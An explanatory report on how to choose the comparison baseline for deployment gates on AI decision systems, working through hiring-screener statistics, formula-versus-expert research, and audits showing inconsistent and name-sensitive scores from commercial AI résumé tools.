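# Choosing the Baseline for Deployment Gates on AI Decision Systems

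## What is a deployment gate, and what can a system be compared with?

A deployment gate is a test with a stated pass mark that an AI system must meet before an organisation puts it into use. Gates matter most where software helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, release from custody or treat, and how much to pay. To run a gate, an assessor needs a baseline to compare the system's performance with. For a hiring tool, the baseline might be a lottery, the managers who choose now, or a better method the employer has never tried, and the same tool can do better than one of these and worse than another.

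In an invented example, an employer receives 500 applications for a skilled job and hires 100 of the applicants, the top 20%. A vendor offers it an AI résumé screener that scores each applicant's likely performance in the job. The screener has an operational validity of .30, which means roughly that its scores correlate at .30 with later job performance. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the employer would hire strictly in order of score, with no interview afterwards. Its managers currently choose through unstructured interviews, in which each manager asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. The employer has to decide whether .30 is good enough, which it cannot do from that number alone.

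### AI decision systems and the people who set their gates

The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition. An AI decision system is one whose output is used to make a decision about somebody, whether or not a person approves the decision.

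Regulators tend to use broader definitions. The California Civil Rights Council's *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024) covers any computational process that makes employment decisions or helps people make them. The final rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025 according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, also cover both kinds of process. The National Law Review reports that they list statistics and other data processing alongside machine learning, so a spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants would seem to count. The invented screener counts under either definition, even if a manager made the final decision.

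The deploying organisation often sets the gate itself. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with some independence. Its worked example is a safety review for kidney injury after a CT scan with contrast dye. The deployer writes down the workflow, a set of representative cases, and the reliability and risk limits it will accept. It runs the agent on those cases to find the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that stays within the limits, then fixes that arrangement and tests it on held-back cases. The deployer chooses the pass mark, which is an absolute level.

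*When Not to Automate* (2026) sets out five gates, in sequence, for an organisation thinking of automating a role. At the first, the organisation checks for a minimum net benefit, which by default means direct cost savings. The system is therefore compared with the cost of the present arrangement, and a screening tool could pass by being cheaper even if it predicted nothing. The protocol uses this check only as a quick filter before a fuller risk analysis. The result of failing depends on the gate. A role that fails any of the first three stays with people. If it fails the fourth, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails the fifth, AI assists while a human decides.

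Regulators also set gates, sometimes without giving a number, as when the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. When a system would replace an existing procedure, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) calls comparison with that procedure an easy option. The right level may still be lower than the old procedure's, or higher, for instance because people find it harder to contest a machine's decision. Where no earlier procedure exists, the choice of level is more plainly a value judgement. Choosing a baseline is therefore separate from setting a pass mark. An employer can use its current interviews as the baseline and then require the screener to match them or beat them by some margin, or let it fall slightly short in return for a lower cost.

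### How an outside assessor grades the comparison

Kim and colleagues built their assurance framework for assessors outside the team that made the system. The assessors interview the people who commissioned, designed, built and use it, and collect data, code and documentation. They fill in a "maturity matrix", a rubric with four levels from Lagging to Industry-Leading. Most rows have one half for the process the team followed and one for the outcome. One row, which assessors apply when a team is still deciding whether the system is worth building, directly concerns the baseline.

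| Level | What the team considered | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Neither the existing approach nor any simpler non-AI option | No reason to think the system better than the status quo on any relevant dimension |
| Basic | The existing approach | Some reason to think it better than the status quo on all key dimensions, such as scale and speed |
| Intermediate | The existing approach and some simple non-AI options, in limited depth | Strong reason to think it better than the status quo, and some reason to think it better than simple non-AI options |
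| Industry-Leading | A sufficient number of non-AI options, in great depth | Strong reason to think it better than both |

At the testing stage, assessors return to the comparison and check whether the team can conclude that the system delivers its intended benefits relative to the status quo and other options. Performing better than chance earns no credit at any level. A single Lagging mark puts a stage below "baseline industry expectations", and a single Basic mark keeps it from the top rating. The system's overall rating is that of its weakest stage, so a team that considered only the status quo cannot earn the top rating, however well its system performs.

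Hiring tools are likely to fall into gaps in the rubric. A screener that is faster than the managers but predicts worse is not quite Lagging, because it is better on one dimension, and not Basic, because it is not better on all of them. The assessor has to use judgement. The team also chooses the alternatives from those it thought of, and these rows do not require it to look for the method with the strongest evidence.

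Kim and colleagues describe assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary. The process ends in a rating and recommendations, so it works as a gate only if somebody requires a rating before launch. One of the six experts they interviewed could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The process has had only small trials so far, on a document-tagging tool at a private firm, with four interviewees, and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, with seven. The researchers collected no performance records in either trial, so the half of the matrix that covers outcomes remains largely untested. The interviews gave one reason to make the comparison early. Staff at the private firm, which never deployed its tool, said the business had wanted to show it was doing something in AI, and one described "building something that no one was asking for".

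### Three baselines

Chance is the lowest baseline. For the invented employer it means drawing 100 names at random from the 500.

The incumbent process is how the organisation makes the decision now, usually through people, with all its steps and costs. Here, it is the managers' unstructured interviews. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the average validity of such interviews at .19.

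The best validated alternative is the feasible method with the strongest evidence of predicting the outcome, whether or not the organisation uses it. In hiring, a good example is the structured interview, in which the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. Its average validity of .42 is the highest of the methods Sackett and colleagues list. They also note that structured interviews do not suit high-volume screening. An employer could perhaps interview 500 applicants this way, but for 50,000 it would probably have to use a method with lower validity.

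People sometimes mix up these baselines. Teaching slides from the University of Oklahoma define the usefulness of a hiring test as the improvement over what would have happened without it, which sounds like a comparison with the incumbent. But they define the base rate for that comparison as the share of employees who succeed under random selection "or the old selection procedure", and those two rates differ if the old procedure works better than random selection.

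### From a correlation to a gain

The criterion is the outcome that a method is supposed to predict. In hiring research it is usually overall job performance, and Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, report that most studies measured this through supervisors' ratings. Validity, written r, is the correlation between a method's scores and the criterion. It runs from 0, no better than chance, to 1, perfect prediction. An r of .30 means that applicants who score one standard deviation above average on the screener will, on average, perform .30 of a standard deviation above average in the job. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation above the mean is ahead of about 84% of people.)

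Observed validity is the correlation that researchers find in their data. It tends to be too low, because employers see the performance only of people they hired and supervisors rate that performance imperfectly. Operational validity is an estimate of the correlation for the whole applicant pool if performance were measured without error, made by correcting statistically for both problems. Researchers dispute how large the corrections should be, so published values such as .19 and .42 are open to argument.

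To turn r into something an employer can value, researchers use a formula from the psychologist H. E. Brogden, dating from the 1940s:

average performance of those hired = r × average standardised score of those hired

Both averages are in standard deviations above the mean of the applicant pool. The second depends only on the share of applicants the employer hires. If scores are normally distributed, the cut-off for the top 20% is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the height of the bell curve at that point, 0.28, by the share above the cut-off, 0.20, gives 1.40, so the top 20% score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by r gives the part of this advantage that carries over into the job.

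| Way of choosing the top 20% | r | Average performance of those hired, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .27 |
| The invented AI screener | .30 | .42 |
| Structured interview | .42 | .59 |

The gain is proportional to r, so the screener delivers 30% of the gain that a perfect predictor would. People often square the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for. For the screener that share is only 9%, which makes the tool sound much less useful than it is.

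The size of a standard deviation in output varies by job. Schmidt and Hunter estimate it at 32% of average output for skilled work. At that rate, the screener's gain of .42 standard deviations is about 13% more output per person than random hiring would produce. The percentage is less certain than the gain in standard deviations, because estimates of the spread in output differ considerably.

The formula also assumes a roughly straight-line relationship between scores and performance, an employer that hires from the top down, and applicants who accept. The gain shrinks if the best candidates tend to turn the job down, or if the employer is less selective. Hiring the top half instead of the top fifth cuts the average standardised score of those hired from 1.40 to 0.80, and the screener's gain from .42 to .24. Schmidt and Hunter say that employers typically hire between 30% and 70% of applicants,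 so the invented employer is more selective than most.

The table gives each method's gain over random hiring. When an employer already has a selection method, Schmidt and Hunter replace r with the difference between the new method's validity and the old one's. Random hiring is the special case where the old validity is zero.

It is easy to use random selection as the baseline without noticing. *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection*, a software manual by Gempp (2026), documents a function for this calculation that uses random selection by default. In one example, an employer uses a method with a validity of .35 to hire 100 people from the top 20% for three years, and a standard deviation of performance is worth 50,000 a year. After costs, the method is worth about 7.3 million compared with random selection, but only about 3.1 million compared with an existing procedure that has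 a validity of .20.

In the 1980s the US government published a much larger estimate based on the same assumption. John Hunter, Schmidt's co-author, calculated for the Department of Labor that hiring by an aptitude test through the public Employment Service could raise productivity by about $80 billion a year. He assumed a validity of .5, a standard deviation of output equal to 40% of wages and an employer hiring the top 10%, and he treated the Employment Service's existing methods as equivalent to random selection. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, an expert committee's chapter published by the National Academies Press, rejects all of these inputs. It finds no convincing evidence that the existing methods were no better than random selection. It also points out that Hunter had raised his validity figure because the workers in his studies had already been through selection, a correction that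 makes little sense if that selection was random.

The committee estimated that adding the test would likely raise validity by .1 where an employer already chose reasonably well and by .3 where its choices were effectively random. By these estimates, the baseline alone can change the benefit threefold. After its other corrections, the committee's estimate ranged from $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

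## What does it show that a system beats chance?

A system beats chance when its output has even a slight real connection with the outcome. Chance is the easiest baseline to use because an assessor can work out what it would achieve without studying how the organisation makes decisions now. What counts as chance depends on the measure.

### Chance on different measures

For a correlation, chance is 0. When the outcome has only two values, such as good hire and bad hire, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good hire has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 1 means that every good hire outscores every bad one, and a system that guesses has an AUC of .5. A lottery among applicants selects purely by chance, so if half of the applicants would perform above the average for the pool, about half of the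 people it picks will too.

The table shows the methods from the invented hiring example on all three scales. It assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves, that a good hire is anyone who would outperform the average applicant, and that the employer hires the top 20%.

| Method | r | AUC | Good hires out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | .50 | 50 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .59 | 61 |
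| The invented AI screener | .30 | .64 | 67 |
| Structured interview | .42 | .69 | 74 |

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, each already labelled as a fit or not. On average, 57% of the CVs for each job were labelled a fit, so a random ranking would fill 57% of the top five places with fitting candidates. Laya, an openly available model, filled 59.9% of them, and its AUC of .520 was too close to .5 to rule out chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol reached AUCs of .647 and .636, about the same as the invented screener. The labels only record whether a CV matches a job description, so these figures do not measure how well the models predict performance at work.

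### Accuracy and the commonest outcome

The chance level for accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, depends on how common each outcome is. A system can score well by always predicting the most common outcome.

Suppose an employer hires 1,000 people and 900 of them complete their probation. A tool that predicts "will complete" for everybody is right 90% of the time, but it is worthless because it identifies none of the 100 people who fail. A second tool flags 150 people as likely to fail, and 60 of them do.

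| | Always predicts "will complete" | Flags 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 900 who complete | 900 | 810 |
| Right about the 100 who fail | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

A tool that flags people can be less accurate than one that makes the same prediction for everyone, yet far more useful. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people with and without the outcome, shows the difference because a constant prediction always scores 50% on it. Readers therefore can't judge a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy without knowing the share of cases with the most common outcome.

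### Significant but useless

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For a correlation, the threshold is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of cases, or about .20 with 100 cases, .02 with 10,000, and .002 with a million.

A vendor with records on 10,000 hires could truthfully report that a screener with a validity of .02 predicts performance significantly better than chance. An employer who used it to hire the top 20% of applicants would raise average performance by .03 of a standard deviation over a lottery. The managers' unstructured interviews already raise it by .27.

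Small samples cause the opposite problem. With 50 hires, the threshold for significance is about .28, so a screener with an observed validity of .25 would fail the test even though it might be better than the interviews.

Very steady scores can also make tiny differences statistically significant. Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns scores without writing any text. Adding a typically Asian name to a CV lowered JEV's score by 0.11 points out of 100 compared with adding a typically White one. This difference was statistically significant with only 572 CVs because JEV's scores hardly vary from run to run.

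### Unreliable scores

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation, from 0 to 1, that comes from stable differences between people. The rest is random error. If the same people go through the same procedure twice, the correlation between their two sets of scores estimates the reliability.

Random error has no connection with job performance, so only the stable part of a score can predict anything. This gives a simple formula:

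validity = (correlation of the stable part with the criterion) × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity is at most the square root of reliability. A score with a reliability of .81 can have a validity of up to .90, and one with a reliability of .25 can have a validity of up to .50.

The limit is loose, since the invented screener's validity of .30 requires a reliability of only .09. Even when a system's validity is well below the limit, noise makes it lower than the validity of the stable part of its scores. If the screener's reliability were .50, a noise-free version would have a validity of .42, as good as a structured interview. The employer could achieve part of that improvement by running the screener several times on each CV and averaging the scores. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging four runs would raise the reliability to .80 and the validity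 to .38.

Commercial recruitment software can score identical applications differently. In *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International reports testing two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, on free trials in January and February 2026. Its staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each job, they submitted the same CV to all ten listings. Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was steadier with the technologist's CV, giving it 28% eight times out of ten. But when the staff submitted a version of that CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal's scores for identical copies included 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's AI interviews, the same scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

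Differences of this size can decide an application. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a rule that the staff set up in Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. The rule would have rejected the legal officer's CV in two cases out of ten if applied to the earlier scores. When the staff switched it on, the software applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

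The test also raised some doubt about what the scores measure. Both platforms tended to score the ChatGPT CVs above the ones the staff had written, even though the technologist's ChatGPT CV still had placeholder text where the degree should have been. Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV closely tailored to a job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. It accepted that scores may vary somewhat, and pointed out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the score. Manatal did not respond.

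Privacy International used only two CVs for each job, so its results cannot give a reliability figure. Reliability depends on how much applicants differ as well as on the noise in their scores. Suppose that repeated scores for one CV have a standard deviation of half a point. If the applicants' stable scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliability is .90. If the applicants are much alike and their stable scores also have a standard deviation of half a point, reliability is .50.

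Even a very reliable system can treat individuals inconsistently. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the 572 CVs seven times with each model. GPT-6 Luna's reliability was .94, which puts almost no limit on its validity. Yet in an average run, 30% of the CVs with the best average scores dropped out of the top five for their job. For GPT-6.1 Sol, with a reliability of .99, the figure was 18%. Ties at the cut-off explain some of these changes. Swapping one borderline candidate for another probably matters little to the employer, but it matters a great deal to the candidates.

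A perfectly consistent system can still be useless. Laya, the model that could not be distinguished from chance, gave each CV the same score on all seven runs. But trivial edits changed its shortlist. Adding one line with a name or a demographic detail to the top of a CV pushed between 12% and 24% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five.

### How large is a correlation of .2 to .4?

Most selection methods that beat chance do so with correlations between about .2 and .4, and researchers disagree about how to describe them. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) began an exchange on the subject in the journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology*. It objects to the common practice of squaring an observed correlation of .20 to get 4%, then concluding that the test explains almost nothing about performance.

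They object to the criterion, because supervisors' ratings reflect the employee's work but also how lenient the supervisor is and how well the two get on. Foster and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings comes from the person rated. An applicant who takes a test has usually not met the future supervisor, so the test cannot predict the rest. They therefore divide the 4% by a ceiling of 25% and conclude that the test explains 16% of the variation it could explain. By the same method, ability tests, structured interviews, personality inventories and measures of emotional intelligence together explain about 66%.

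Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, agree that the tests work well but reject the method of squaring the correlation and dividing by 25%. Squaring distorts comparisons, because it makes a correlation of .40 look four times as large as one of .20 when it is only twice as large. With an observed correlation of .60, the method gives an impossible 144%. They also show that dividing by 25% amounts to a familiar correction for unreliable ratings with the reliability set at .25, whereas most meta-analyses put it at .50 to .60. Oh and Le would keep the correlation itself, corrected in the usual way, because a selection method's economic value is proportional to the correlation, not its square.

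Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, challenge the 25% figure, which covers only what all raters share across every aspect of the job. Supervisors may also agree with one another about things that an employee's peers do not see, and selection tests can predict some of that too. They reanalyse the main study behind the 25% and find that 52.5% to 67.7% of the relevant variation is predictable.

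For a test with an observed correlation of .20, the estimate depends considerably on the choice of ceiling. The last column gives the gain over random hiring when an employer hires the top 20%.

| Share of rating variation that a test could predict | Share of it explained | Corrected validity | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 4% | .20 | .28 |
| 67.7% (Sackett and colleagues) | 5.9% | .24 | .34 |
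| 50–60% (cited by Oh and Le) | 7–8% | .26–.28 | .36–.40 |
| 25% (Foster and colleagues) | 16% | .40 | .56 |

Ozkum (2024), in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?*, simulated 1,000 cases. The tests explained 9.8% of the part of the ratings due to the person rated, whereas the ceiling method implied about 56%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Ozkum generated the test scores from the overall performance variable, which seems to build in a link between the tests and the parts of a rating that Foster and colleagues say tests cannot predict.

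Cucina and Hayes (2024), in *E Pluribus Unum?*, also prefer r to its square, but they mainly object to relying on supervisors' ratings at all. They recommend adding job knowledge tests and hands-on work tests. As an example of the problem, they cite an official review of promotions at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where candidates' average ratings were close to a perfect 5.

The case for r is stronger for a deployment gate, which is concerned with the gain from a method. The percentage of a ceiling measures how much room is left for a better method. The dispute also matters less for a gate than the table might suggest, because if an assessor judges two methods against the same ratings, correcting for any ceiling raises both validities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Comparing a corrected figure for one method with an uncorrected figure for the other would be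 unfair.

### When chance is the right comparison

Chance is the right baseline if the organisation has no other way of selecting people. A charity with 500 applicants for 100 training places, for example, might otherwise draw lots. Any improvement on the lottery is then a real gain, to weigh against the cost of the system and the loss of equal odds for every applicant.

Comparing a system with chance is also a sensible first check on a product that comes with no evidence. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The National Law Review quotes the agency's allegation that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The coin-toss comparison holds if the test contained about as many human texts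 as AI ones. If 60% of the texts had been AI-written, a detector that called everything AI would have scored 60%. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

A clean bias audit does not show that a system beats chance, since a lottery would also pass by giving every group the same odds. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested résumé scoring on eight AI platforms and found that several models that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

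Where a system would replace an existing method, beating chance is only a minimum requirement. Foster and colleagues are optimistic about existing tests, but they still expect the makers of a new test to show that it predicts as well as whatever it would replace. If the invented employer replaced its managers' interviews, which have a validity of .19, with a screener that has a validity of .10, the average performance of its hires would fall by .13 of a standard deviation. At the rate given earlier for skilled work, that is about 4% of output per person. With records on 400 hires, the vendor could still report that the screener beats chance by a statistically significant margin.

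## How accurate is the human process a system would replace?

People who choose among applicants, patients or prisoners usually predict better than chance, but a simple formula that uses the same facts often predicts better. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s. In holistic judgement, a person forms an overall view of the facts, alone or in a meeting, while in mechanical combination a fixed rule turns the facts into a score. Adding up an applicant's marks on three tests is mechanical even if a person does it.

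### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons of clinicians with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He was cautious about generalising. Nearly all the studies predicted one of three things: success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a web page of long quotations from the book. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, explain that the one exception had inflated statistics and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

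*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a much larger review that pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl had already described its data, which covered 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. In every study, clinicians and formulas made predictions about the same people, and the formula never had more information than the clinician. The review counted one method as better only if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct, or between correlations of .57 and .50. By that rule, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

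Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. That is a reasonable way to choose a method, but lower cost is not evidence of greater accuracy. More than half of these formulas would fail a gate that required them to predict clearly better than the people they would replace.

The closest evidence on hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students to compare expert judgment with a formula. The experts knew the jobs and organisations and worked from test scores, interviews and practical exercises. The formula used the same information as far as possible.

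| Outcome | Samples | Formula with ideal weights | Formula applied to new people | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The table has two columns for the formula, one generous and one cautious, because a formula with weights fitted to one group predicts less well for the next. For job performance, the formula's validity was 57% higher than the experts' on the generous estimate and 43% higher on the cautious one. An employer hiring the top 20% would gain .17 to .22 of a standard deviation in performance by using the formula. For advancement, the formula has no lead on the cautious estimate. The training result comes from only 188 people.

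Even simple formulas predicted job performance better than the experts did. In five of the nine samples, the formula was an average or sum of the scores, with no fitted weights, and its correlation with job performance was .07 to .12 higher than the experts' in all five. One of the other four samples is weaker evidence because it compares results from two research reviews, and the assessors may have had different information. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct any of these correlations, so the correlations are not directly comparable with corrected figures such as .19 for unstructured interviews.

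### Why experts lose accuracy

To explain the gap, Kuncel and colleagues use the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge sees a set of cues, such as a test score and an answer in an interview, gives each one some weight and arrives at a prediction. Accuracy falls if the judge's usual weights differ from the best ones, and it falls further if the judge changes the weights from one applicant to the next. It rises if the judge notices something that no fixed weighting captures. The parts fit into one equation:

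judge's validity = (best formula's validity × match of weights × consistency) + insight

Suppose the best formula has a validity of .44. If a judge's usual weights match the formula's closely (.90), but the judge applies them unevenly (.70) and adds no insight, the judge's validity is .44 × .90 × .70, or .28. The .90 and .70 are invented, but they show how modest faults can produce a gap as large as the one in the hiring studies. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research usually put the insight term at or near zero.

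The equation also explains the odd finding that a formula built from a judge's past predictions consistently predicts better than the judge. The formula uses the judge's usual weights, which researchers work out from those predictions, but applies them without the judge's lapses. In the example, its validity would be .44 × .90, or .40.

Meehl described judges who could recognise the relevant facts but could not combine them into a valid prediction. Skilled readers rated specific features of case files, and a crude index built from their ratings correlated at .52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When three of these readers predicted progress directly from the same files, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. Experts may fail partly because they are distracted. Kuncel and colleagues think experts give too much weight to whatever stands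 out, perhaps including a candidate's manner, but call for more research on this.

This evidence does not automatically apply to AI systems. Grove and Meehl count a computer program as mechanical if its predictions are precisely reproducible. Recruitment software that gives identical CVs different scores does not meet that description, and it probably loses accuracy in the same way an inconsistent manager does.

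### What people know that the formula does not

Managers often object that they know things about a candidate that no formula includes. The studies Grove and Meehl reviewed test this objection fairly well, because in most of them the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more. In an early example, Theodore Sarbin compared a clerk's and counsellors' predictions of the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form, another interviewer's notes and their own interview. For women, the correlation with grades was .69 for the counsellors and .70 for the clerk. For men, it was .35 and .45. Meehl's book treats the difference as insignificant, while the 1996 article calls the men's gap significant.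 Either way, the counsellors did not predict grades better than the clerk, despite their extra information.

Experts are still useful for collecting information. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Their predictions were compared with those from a 30-item scale, many of whose items were themselves impressions from psychiatric examinations. The scale predicted the right category of outcome for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the staff did so for about 45%. An employer could likewise keep its interviewers, have them rate each candidate, and combine the ratings with a fixed rule.

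Holistic judgement still has some value. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor integrated several kinds of evidence about one candidate, and found that the assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. Some practitioners argue that a person can adapt when the job changes, whereas a formula goes out of date. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of jobs have been stable for decades, and that a formula keeps most of its predictive power even when its weights are somewhat wrong.

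### Two kinds of interview

The accuracy of a human process can depend heavily on how people carry it out. The invented employer's unstructured interviews have an average validity of .19 and its structured interviews .42, although both figures rest on corrections that researchers dispute. Structure probably helps for the same reason a formula does, by leaving less room for inconsistency, though people still make the judgements.

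Interview validity also varies widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues put the lower end of the 80% range for unstructured interviews at −.01, so in about one workplace in ten such interviews predict no better than a lottery. The lower end for structured interviews is .18, about the same as the average for unstructured ones. If validities follow a bell curve with the spread they report, the invented screener, at .30, would predict worse than unstructured interviews at about a quarter of employers and better than structured interviews at about a quarter.

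An employer would therefore benefit from measuring the validity of its own interviews, but a small employer can't measure it precisely. With records on 100 hires, an observed validity of .19 is compatible with a true validity from about 0 to .37. The published average may then be the better guide, along with what the employer knows about how its managers conduct interviews.

### The average judge, the best judge or a panel

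Meehl thought it important to know whether some clinicians could consistently beat the formula, but only five of his studies reported clinicians separately. In one, 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students after interviewing them. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate, but not significantly so. In another, three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 students. All four correlations were in the .60s, and the equation's was the second highest.

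The judge who scores best in a group may just be the luckiest. The 14 counsellors saw an average of about 39 students each. If 14 equally good judges each had a true validity of .30, the top one would typically show a validity above .50 on that many cases. An assessor who wants to use the best judge as the baseline therefore has to identify that person on one set of cases and measure their accuracy on another. Seniority is a poor way to identify the best judge, because Grove and Meehl found that experience and professional training made little or no difference to accuracy.

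The judges' average accuracy, weighted by the number of cases each one handles, describes what an organisation would give up better than the best judge's accuracy does, because even a manager who really is the best may not have time to see 500 applicants. The best judge is relevant if the organisation could realistically send all its cases to that person or teach the others to judge the same way.

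Tests of AI systems use both kinds of bar. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with researchers at planning experiments, sets its bar at the best of at least two expert attempts at each task. This bar rises with the number of attempts. If the attempts are equally skilled and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a typical attempt, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead report the percentage of people a system outperforms. They prefer the 99th percentile to the top human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

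A group can set a higher bar than an individual. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasting researchers now often define the "superforecaster" level as the pooled predictions of several experts, and that one contest pits AI systems against groups of about ten. Pooling works for the same reason as averaging several runs of a noisy screener. If one manager's interview ratings had a reliability of .50, averaging the ratings of four managers who interviewed separately would raise their validity from .19 to .24. Kuncel and colleagues consider averaging across raters the most promising way to improve expert judgement, but it is expensive because each applicant would need four interviews.

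### The whole process and its costs

Most employers sift résumés, interview a shortlist and then meet to decide. A résumé screener replaces only the sift, so the interviewers' accuracy is the wrong baseline. The fair comparison is between the final choices that result from the old sift and those that result from the new one, with the same interviews after each. Kuncel and colleagues point out that if managers ignore a valid test, it adds cost without affecting hiring.

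Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. They take the term from a 2022 study by Johnson and Zhang of how housing authorities decide who gets vouchers first. Those authorities used priority categories that mixed several aims, including rewarding local ties, meeting health needs and favouring people traditionally seen as deserving. Scoring such a process on how well it predicts one housing outcome would judge it against a goal nobody had set, so an assessor first has to ask what the current process is for.

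Costs belong in the comparison too. Meehl worked out that deciding about a patient in a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But the human can also cost less. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually interpreted the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20. Liu and colleagues recommend counting the total cost of owning a system, including the staff and resources needed to develop and maintain it.

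### What a sound human baseline needs

An assessor who has no reliable records of human performance can recruit people and test them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and its rules on human baselines would also suit a hiring tool. A report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how they scored. It should also explain how the human test differed from the AI system's and how the testers elicited the participants' performance. For more detail, the standard refers readers to recommendations on human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), who note that some developers claim a score "above human average" without defining whose average, and advise testers to calculate in advance how many participants they need.

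Whether a model beats the human baseline can depend on which people are tested. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares AI models with people at judging whether the word "they" refers to one person or several. Online crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. A model that was right 75% of the time would beat the crowdworkers but not the students. Meehl had a similar concern about his own evidence, doubting that "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" was a fair sample of clinical skill.

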